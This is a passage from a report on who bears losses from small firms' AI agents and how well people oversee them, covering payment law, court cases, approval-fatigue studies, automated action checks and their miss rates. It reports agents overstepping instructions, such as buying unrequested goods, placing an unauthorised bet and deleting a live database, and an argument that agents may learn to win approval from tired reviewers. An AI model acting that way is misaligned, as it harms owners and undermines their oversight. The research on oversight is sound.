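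The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned false information that a customer had relied on. The promise of a gift often isn't an enforceable contract, so a coffee-machine customer who did nothing in response to the free-month offer might have no claim. A customer who turned down a rival supplier because of the offer would have a stronger claim. A dispute over $120 is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, so the owner must choose between honouring the offers and sending an embarrassing correction.

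In August 2026, a US federal appeals court wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents (Smith, 2026).

### Card and bank protections

Many owners know that a bank will refund a fraudulent payment from a personal account. That protection is much weaker for a business account, and it was not designed for an agent that the account holder had invited in. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains most of the US rules:

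| How the firm paid | Main US rule | What it means for the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Personal bank account | Regulation E | The law presumes that the owner authorised the payment, because the owner gave the agent the login |
| Personal credit card | Regulation Z | The agent probably had authority to pay, but the owner can dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
| Business credit card | Parts of Regulation Z | The limit on liability for unauthorised use applies, but the right to dispute goods generally does not |
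| Transfer from a business bank account | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | If the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the firm, even if nobody authorised it |

Experian's *What Is Regulation E and How Can It Help You?* confirms that Regulation E does not cover business accounts. A firm can still ask its card issuer for a chargeback, a reversal of the payment under the card network's rules, but the seller can reply that it delivered what the agent ordered.

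Goodwin considers the question of whether the customer or the bank pays largely settled. A customer who hands login details to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, unless the bank breached its own security procedures or already knew that the customer had withdrawn permission. An owner who finds an agent misusing an account should therefore tell the bank immediately, as well as disconnect the agent.

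Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express had announced protection against erroneous purchases by registered AI agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November, describes American Express as the only card provider that offers such protection, but American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes it as a future offering. It will apply only to eligible customers whose agent is registered and sends American Express an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. Before relying on the protection, an owner should check that it has started and that it covers both the firm's card and its agent.

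A small firm can also lose money as the seller. If a customer's agent orders the wrong coffee machine, the customer may dispute the charge. The card issuer credits the customer, but the merchant usually bears the loss. A merchant with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose the ability to accept cards. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to shift this risk to the company that provides the agent, but smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

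### What payment records can prove

If the firm blames the supplier for the filters, the outcome depends on what the owner asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to provide those records. Its digitally signed files, called mandates, can record the user's instructions, the contents of the basket and the payment. A signature lets the shop and the card issuer check who approved a file and whether anyone has altered it.

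A record like this can show what each company knew, but it does not determine who repays the money. Suppose the owner had signed an instruction to buy water filters for up to $2,000. The order for $1,920 is within that limit, so the record would help the shop's case against the firm. If the owner had signed for "twelve filters, no more than $200", the same system would probably have stopped the order or proved that it broke the limit.

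Records that each company keeps separately are even less useful. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's supplier can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. Weeks earlier, the user may have given the agent permission to use the shop, and the shop receives that permission without the new instruction.

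The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST, the government's standards institute, to find or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. It would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the shop's order and the payment. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

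Visa already requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction and keep records. According to Goodwin, a provider that follows these rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but customers can still claim that the agent went beyond its authority.

### Websites that restrict agents

An agent can make the right purchase and still cause trouble if the website forbids agents. The main legal test is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and in November 2025 it sued under US and Californian computer-access laws. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

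The appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August. Comet runs on the user's computer, which exchanges data with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, but those servers never contact Amazon directly. Smith concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed it. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

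The decision is reassuring about hacking law, but it makes the contract between the user and the website more important. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, cites an earlier case in which the data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn under the same hacking law. A court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. A small firm is more likely to lose its account than to face a bill of that size, but losing the account could be worse for a firm that sells through Amazon.

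The ruling may also not cover every agent. Ropes & Gray warns that the result could change if an agent is designed differently, and ChatGPT Work's cloud browser and similar products contact websites from the supplier's servers, not the user's computer.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling on Perplexity (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, having begun to block Meta's Muse agent the evening before (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). People who sent Muse to the store got a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

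Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* require any agent that uses its seller services to identify itself as automated, follow Amazon's Agent Policy and stop if Amazon asks. Sellers who replied to the notice asked whether the requirements covered ordinary software that collects new orders, or services that claim refunds on sellers' behalf. An agent that logs in through a browser may not identify itself, and its owner may have no way to make it do so.

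### When EU law requires human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates how businesses use AI, but it does not set out who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Under the Act, a business that uses an AI system in its work is a *deployer*. A deployer that uses an agent to chase invoices or order supplies has few duties, mainly about what its staff know about AI.

Some uses are *high-risk* and bring far more duties. They include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring employees' performance and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. An agent that only saves CVs to a folder may fall under an exception for narrow procedural tasks, but if the owner asks it to rank applicants for a technician's job, the high-risk rules almost certainly apply.

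The firm must then assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. In a firm of five, this is usually the owner. The firm must also follow the supplier's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell candidates that it is using the system in decisions about them, and tell employees before using such a system on them at work.

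A firm that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system, so that it becomes high-risk, can take on the much heavier duties of a *provider*, the company that puts a system on the market. These include technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. An owner could arguably take on these duties with a single instruction, by telling a general-purpose office agent to rank job applicants. Using recruitment software that its maker sells for that purpose avoids this problem.

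The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. A firm should check the date in the current consolidated text before using an agent for either. For a small firm, the maximum fine for breaking the deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. A small firm with a turnover of €500,000 could therefore be fined up to €15,000.

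### Personal data and insurance

The email about the free month could also expose customers' personal data. If the agent put all 40 addresses in the "To" line, every customer could see who the others were. Under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, the firm is normally the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to use the data, so it is responsible for the disclosure even though a supplier's software sent the email. Once the firm learns of a breach, it has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The firm also needs a data-processing contract with any supplier that handles personal data on its behalf. Suppliers usually include one in business plans but may not offer one with a personal subscription.

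Insurance may cover some of these losses, but an owner can't count on it. Cyber policies typically cover attacks and data breaches, and professional liability policies typically cover claims that a firm did its work badly. An agent's mistake of ordering too many filters fits neither. General liability insurance is also becoming less certain to cover agents' mistakes, because in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An owner can ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers mistaken emails, payments and deletions by an agent, and whether it requires a person to approve such actions.

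### Whether suppliers should bear more of the loss

Under current rules, a small firm usually bears the loss from an agent's mistake unless it can persuade someone else to share it. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that some researchers consider this the defining weakness of AI agents. In its example, a user asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, but the agent loses the money on an unauthorised bet and nobody has to pay the user back.

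The main argument for making suppliers bear more of the loss is that they can do more to prevent mistakes. A supplier can study failures across millions of tasks and correct the model for everyone, while an owner sees only a few failures and cannot inspect the model. The supplier also chooses the default settings, and Anthropic has made automatic approval the default on the plans that small firms buy. If a supplier's liability is capped at a year's fees, it has less financial reason to prevent a $50,000 mistake than the customer who would suffer it. Suppliers could also spread the cost of rare accidents over all their customers, as card companies do with fraud.

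Suppliers can reasonably object to covering every loss. The owner decides which accounts the agent can reach and how clearly to instruct it, and no supplier can know that a firm waits 15 days before chasing an invoice. If suppliers had to pay for every mistake, they would probably charge more or remove the tools that send messages and make payments. Some owners would also take less care. Many mistakes are also hard to trace, since a vague instruction, a wrong entry in the books and a model error can all lead to the same bad email.

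Amazon and Perplexity argued in court over who was responsible for the actions of Perplexity's AI assistant. Perplexity maintained that the assistant had no intent beyond the user's instructions, so the user was responsible for its actions. Amazon replied that the assistant acted autonomously and that Perplexity's servers directed it. Smith sided with Perplexity only on the meaning of "access" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including claims for harm.

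The EU has moved a little toward making suppliers pay. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and not for data used for professional purposes or property used exclusively for work. A café could not claim under it for booking records that its agent destroyed. In 2025, the Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

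A fairer division would depend on the cause of the loss. When an agent breaks a clear, recorded limit, as in the shirt example, the supplier should pay because it can best prevent the loss, and any cap on its liability should not be so low that the claim is worthless. The firm has a weaker claim when the agent makes a plausible guess about something the owner left open. The supplier would bear the loss on the 120 filters if the owner had written "twelve filters, not boxes", but the firm would find it harder to recover the money if the message had said only "twelve more of the usual".

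## Whether people catch an agent's errors when asked to approve

A small firm usually bears the loss from its agent's mistakes. Asking a person to approve an action prevents a loss only if that person reads the request, understands what the action would do and refuses it when it is wrong. *Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that follows many routine permission prompts. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect a person's response to the first prompt of the day as easily as to later ones.

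### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, where they approved or refused commands in permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to Auto mode's automated action check.

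The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases in which the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a backup to the check. They refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful cases a day, but the experiment did not test that.

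Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, refusing about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have clicked fastest from the start.

Fatigue cannot explain most of the failure, because about five in six dangerous commands got through even early in a session. Some testers may not have understood what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains. An office prompt can be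 just as uninformative. The coffee-machine owner can't tell from "Archive 41 contacts" that one of them is a restaurant that rings every spring.

### Whether the result applies to an office

Anthropic sells the check and published the result a week before Auto mode became the default in Claude Code. It gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test on its own staff's tool calls, so it does not simply refuse everything. But Anthropic designed it to recognise destructive and irreversible commands, so the 89% may not carry over to errors such as emailing the wrong customer.

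Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. In *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak also write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. They were announcing an automated check for the coding tool Cursor, so they had the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

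Anthropic and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary work.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompt than an owner whose only customer list is at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and they had no customers waiting. The experiment cannot show which difference matters more.

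It also used coding commands, which few owners could judge. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied decisions closer to office work. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond those tasks. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

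The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Their answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read recent bank transactions, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals were harmless, and a traveller might have welcomed the call to the airport. Twelve people approved the permanent deletion of a file that nobody had asked the assistant to touch, which is harder to excuse.

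These participants refused about 60% of the unrequested actions, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. They had the advantages of being able to understand the prompts and seeing only 18 of them. More than a third of the actions were also unrequested, which often reminded participants that the assistant could overstep. An owner who approves a hundred correct reminders before a wrong one appears gets no such warning. The simulation also involved no real money or data, so it shares one weakness with Anthropic's experiment.

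Yan also tested a second group of 44 people, for whom an AI model screened the actions first. The model let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved 46% of those seven. Blocking all ten referred actions would have stopped every unrequested action, but also three of the eleven necessary ones. However, an independent stress test that Yan cites found that automated permission checks missed some actions beyond the user's authority when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

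The remaining 35 people wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This design gave the weakest protection of the three, blocking only 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the prompts came they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. No one can tell from Yan's data why this group approved more than the others. Twenty-three of the 35 chose "ask" for reading private information, although none of the day's tasks required it and "never" would not have interfered with any of them. People in all three groups reported feeling equally in control.

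### Approvals in everyday use

In Anthropic's data from real use, people refuse only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence about whether they catch errors, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The two rates measure different things. A user who rejects a plan often just wants the work done another way, and loses little by rejecting it because the work has not started. Still, the gap is some evidence that people engage more with a question they can answer from their own knowledge. The coffee-machine owner may not know what a merge does to two database records, but would probably object to a plan to "send reminders for any bill more than one day late".

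People may also approve a prompt just to get on with their work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This matters when a product offers to turn approvals into a standing permission. If an owner approved 30 reminders in a hurry, those approvals do not show that the owner wants the agent to send reminders without asking.

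By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without asking for approval, and the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents. Users had let actions run automatically in 80 of the 105, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some incidents counted in both groups. Because these are all reports of failures, they cannot show how often automatic approval works well.

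Someone who considers each prompt carefully can still miss a problem that comes from several actions together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that an action acceptable on its own can complete something the user has forbidden. For example, an owner might approve exporting the customer list to a file, and an hour later approve sending "the file" to a freelance designer. Each request looks reasonable, but together they give every customer's details to an outsider.

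Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in Auto mode (2.4%). This difference does not establish that the automated check works better, because users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, so the two groups may have done different work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. Users who follow that advice do their most dangerous work with manual approval, which would raise its harm rate even if they reviewed every action well.

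The rates also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 160 manual sessions and 420 Auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged Auto sessions contain serious harm. Anthropic gives no numbers that would rule this out, so the comparison is only weak evidence that switching to Auto mode would reduce serious harm.

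### Checking work after the agent has finished

An owner can also let the agent work and then inspect the result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of this with Microsoft Research, described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, asks for approval before irreversible actions and shows a running record of its steps with screenshots.

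In the opening study, participants gave the agent several jobs at once and checked its work, but they missed small errors that changed the result. One job was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Another participant, who ordered food through the agent, believed its record that it had added three items to the basket, although the basket on the screen held only two.

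The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers tested each type of summary on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still copy the wrong price. This helps explain the flowchart's poor result.

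For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the supporting screenshots. They compared it with the original:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

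Participants found errors about 15% faster with the new display but were only slightly more accurate, making 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. They were also more confident when they missed an error, perhaps because the display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had classified as met, correctly or not. All these results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The margin of error for accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the increase in misplaced confidence could be close to zero.

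A larger study also found that people missed errors and were often confident when they did. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who could program to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's program was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two others, and in the remaining two contained an error that the test did not detect. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions. They corrected 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

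In one of these tasks, which resembles bookkeeping, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Participants corrected this error 75% of the time, compared with only 8% for the hardest task.

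In 65 of the 71 cases, people tried to check the work by doing more than running the required test. They produced evidence that could reveal the error in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not recognise it. People often asked the agent to "check" its own solution without saying what to look for, which is a weak check. An owner who asks the agent whether the customer list is now tidy is doing the same.

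Participants paid more attention after an obvious failure, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a visibly failed task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so the result is tentative. If it holds, an owner who has just found a wrong invoice will check the next one carefully but may relax as soon as that one is right.

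Skill in the work itself helped people correct errors. The seven advanced programmers corrected 57% of the hidden errors and the six beginners corrected 17%, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that an owner who knows the customers well may be a better reviewer than an assistant who knows the software well.

### How experienced users oversee agents

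*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. They set limits and wrote standing instructions before a job, agreed on a plan with the agent, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. When they caught it going wrong midway, some found that correcting it was unreliable and that they had to stop it and start again.

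Few of the developers had time to review everything, so most relied on shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it then did, took a passed test as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They checked least when the subject was new to them, because they then tended to trust the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

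Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents small tasks. The developers could also check the work with software tests. A small firm also needs to save time, but it usually has no such test for a payment reminder.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people change how they oversee Claude as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users let more of their sessions run on automatic approval than new users. They also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each action in advance to letting Claude work and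 stepping in when necessary.

That account is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users catch more errors. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may have approved each action only because they had not changed the setting. People who disliked the product had also stopped using it long before their 750th session. Stepping in also works only if the user acts before the agent finishes. A programmer can interrupt a half-finished edit, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the live database in nine seconds. An owner who sees an email leave the outbox is too late to stop it.

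### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these failures will get worse, because using agents weakens the abilities that people need to oversee them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Good oversight requires attention, an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing, independent judgement and knowledge of the work.
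2. Agents make this hard. They produce more material than a person can read, and the user has to get a job done and police the agent at the same time.
3. Under these conditions, people fall back on quick judgements and accept what looks plausible.
4. Over time, people who leave the work to the agent lose the knowledge and critical habits they would need to catch its errors.
5. If developers then treat users' approvals as a sign of success, training may produce agents that are better at winning approval from tired people.

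The conclusion is that people become least able to intervene when they are most needed. This extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, which is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures.

The evidence for the first three premises is good. More skilled programmers caught more hidden errors, and participants who caught an error spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed one. The developers Dhanorkar studied relied on plans and summaries because they could not read everything. The confident mistakes in the experiments are what we would expect from automation bias.

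Premise four has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who may have lost skill after using AI in colonoscopies, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, and developers' own reports of finding it hard to stay engaged. Reduced brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence that someone would miss a wrong invoice, and none of this evidence measures whether people who supervise an agent for a year get worse at catching its errors.

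In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, however, participants caught 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They may have learned to expect traps, as one participant said, but the improvement suggests that quick feedback can help reviewers catch more errors. Small firms often lack that feedback, because a customer who receives an unfair reminder may never complain.

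In premise five, Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop. They explain how it could arise but do not show that it has.

The phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" covers both loss of attention and loss of skill. A person can lose attention over fifty prompts and recover it after a break, but losing the ability to do the books takes months, and rest does not restore it. Anthropic's experiment provides evidence only about loss of attention.

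One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues discuss is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The difference between returning pages and taking actions is real, but the point about speed is less convincing, since better agents may also make fewer errors for people to catch.

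Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that an explanation helps only if the user has the energy and knowledge to question it, and that it can create false confidence. The Microsoft studies support their argument. So does *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well eight AI models could point users to the decisions most worth checking. On records of real coding sessions, the best models scored only about 0.5 out of 1 at identifying these decisions. A tool that misses many important decisions could lead an owner to believe that little needs checking.

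The last objection is that agents will become reliable enough to need no overseer. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, and that some failures will remain because people may want different things from the same agent. Developers also cannot rely on users' ratings to train out these failures, because people often prefer confident, agreeable answers. This reply is persuasive for an office, where even a perfect model could not determine that the owner would rather phone the hotel than send it a reminder.

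Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving human attention for decisions that need judgement and letting software check the rest. This fits Anthropic's results, in which an automated check was far better than the testers at spotting dangerous commands, and people in everyday use rejected plans much more often than single actions.

### Remedies that need a second person

Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose assume an organisation with staff to spare. A sole owner can use only some of them:

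| Remedy | What it involves | Use in a one-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Several people take turns overseeing long or high-stakes work | Impossible |
| Second reviewer | Another person also checks important actions | Only with outside help, such as a bookkeeper |
| Separate roles | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work | Impossible, because the owner wants the job finished |
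| Planted errors | Someone adds known mistakes to see whether the reviewer catches them | Difficult, because owners would recognise their own |
| Rotation | The reviewer switches between tasks, or between work with and without AI | Partly possible, but no fresh colleague can take over |
| Breaks | The reviewer stops before attention fades | Possible |
| Practice | The reviewer regularly does the work without AI | Possible |
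| Deciding first | The reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's | Possible |

In a firm of five, the person who runs the agent can ask a colleague to check its payments, and two people can take turns reading its messages. But if only the owner understands the accounts, a second reviewer adds little beyond another approval.

A sole owner who decides before seeing the agent's answer is less likely to be swayed by it. Before opening the agent's list of overdue customers, the coffee-machine owner could write down who should get a reminder. If the gym is on the agent's list but not on the owner's, the difference is obvious. Doing this for every job would use up much of the time the agent saves, so an owner could realistically do it only for a sample of the work or for the few actions where a mistake would be serious.

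## How a small firm can decide what to check

An owner who has to approve every action soon stops reading the requests. A small firm therefore has to choose which actions a person should check, and find other ways to guard against mistakes in the rest.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes through, *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices the error, and *c* is the cost of looking. The left-hand side is the average loss that one review prevents.

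Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong and each review costs $1, or two minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour. If the reviewer notices 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the owner should review an action only when a mistake would cost more than about $735. A review prevents an average loss of $2.72 when a mistake would cost $2,000, but only about 3 cents when it would cost $20.

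These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often agents make mistakes in small firms' office work, and the testers were judging code. Participants in Yan's office simulation refused about 60% of the unrequested actions. If a reviewer stopped mistakes at that rate, any loss above $167 would justify a review. Rough values are good enough, because losses vary far more than the other inputs. A wrong phone number in the customer list might cost a few cents to correct, while mistakenly offering 39 customers a free month would cost $4,680.

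Reviewing too many actions can also make each review less useful. If a tired reviewer caught only 5% of errors, as may have happened with Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, reviewing the $2,000 action would prevent an average loss of $1, the same as the cost of the review. An owner who stops reviewing the $20 actions may catch more of the $2,000 errors.

The formula doesn't suit rare losses that would ruin the firm. If an action has a one-in-100,000 chance of destroying a business worth $500,000, a review prevents an average loss of 68 cents, so by the formula the firm should skip the review. But an average is a poor guide to a loss the firm can suffer only once, and this reviewer would miss the error about six times in seven anyway. The firm needs a hard limit instead, such as a setting that stops the agent from taking that action.

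### Levels of autonomy

The formula applies to single actions, but an owner also has to decide how much of a whole job to hand over. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose a framework for small and medium-sized companies with six levels of autonomy. The examples in the right-hand column apply it to the coffee-machine firm:

| Level | Role of the AI | Chasing overdue invoices |
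|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The owner does the job and times it |
| 1 | Answers, summarises or drafts | Writes a reminder from details the owner pastes in |
| 2 | Prepares decisions | Ranks the overdue customers and suggests whom to chase |
| 3 | Uses tools, with human approval | Puts drafts in the mailbox for the owner to send |
| 4 | Handles standard cases and refers the rest | Sends ordinary first reminders and refers disputes to the owner |
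| 5 | Works with minimal human involvement | Handles every unpaid bill alone |

Koch and Wellbrock recommend Levels 2 to 4 for most smaller companies and advise against starting at Level 5. They also describe three ways to build an agent. A *read-first* agent can search, compare and draft but cannot change anything in the firm's systems. A *prepare-and-approve* agent prepares emails, records or bookings for a person to confirm. A *standard-case* agent completes narrowly defined cases alone and refers every exception to a person.

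An agent that handles standard cases is useful only to the extent that it can recognise exceptions. The coffee-machine agent could refer the gym's complaint to the owner because the complaint was in an email. But it could not take into account that the owner would rather phone the hotel, whose contract is up for renewal, unless someone had recorded that preference. A "call first" label in the customer database would help more than a longer instruction to use good judgement.

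For each agent, Koch and Wellbrock recommend a one-page *agent charter*. The coffee-machine firm's might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find customers more than 15 days overdue and draft reminders |
| Users | The owner and the office assistant |
| Data sources | Unpaid invoices, PayPal payments, customer email, customer database |
| Allowed actions | Read, draft, suggest changes to contacts |
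| Forbidden actions | Send, merge, delete, pay, refund, offer discounts |
| Person responsible | The owner |
| Measures of success | Minutes saved, drafts corrected, days until customers pay |
| Shutdown | Pause the scheduled task, disconnect the four services, tell the assistant |

The charter requires the owner to decide what "overdue" means, so the agent does not have to guess. But the charter does not block anything, so the owner still has to use a setting to block each forbidden action.

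The framework also includes a score for choosing which job to automate. An owner rates the job from 1 to 5 on nine points, including how often it comes up, how easily someone can verify the result and how risky it is. Risk is scored in reverse, so a riskier job gets fewer points, and a total of 38 or more out of 45 marks a strong candidate. One flaw in adding the ratings is that a job with the worst possible risk rating can still total 41 if it gets full points on everything else. Koch and Wellbrock separately rule out some jobs as starting points, including hiring decisions, legal commitments and large payments made without approval. An owner should apply that list before scoring any jobs.

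Koch and Wellbrock propose this framework but did no field study, and they call for case studies and expert interviews to test it. They also had larger firms in mind, since they divide responsibility among a business owner, IT, security, HR and management. In a firm of five, most of those jobs fall to the owner.

### Controls that work without anyone's attention

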